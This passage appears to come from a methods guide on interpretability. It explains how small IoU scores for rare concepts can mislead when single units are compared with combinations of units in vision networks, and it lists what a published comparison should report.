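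A small error can also be misleading when the score is tiny. In one of their simulations, a concept appears in one image in 1,000, and the unit fires on 5% of all images, including 90% of those with the concept. Its IoU is 0.018. With 10,000 images, chance typically moves this score by about 0.006, a third of its value. A combination that scores twice as high as a unit on such a concept may therefore be no better.

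Rare concepts and those that cover less than about 1% of the image should have their own rows in the results. If 300 common concepts have an average gap of 0.08 and 300 rare ones an average of −0.02, the overall average of 0.03 describes neither group.

### What a published comparison should report

In order of importance:

1. Both held-out scores as well as the gap, with the rules for choosing the unit, its threshold and the probe's settings.
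2. Both scores on the control task and in an untrained network, and the best score after rotation.
3. The effect on the network's output of removing the unit, the combination and matched random controls. Without this test, the claim should cover only what a probe can read.
4. The number of training and test images for each concept, with an interval for the gap.
5. The score for each k, with curves for random units and rotated coordinates.
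6. Results for each concept, with rare and small ones in separate groups.
7. The number of tests, random draws and trained networks, and any choices made after seeing results.
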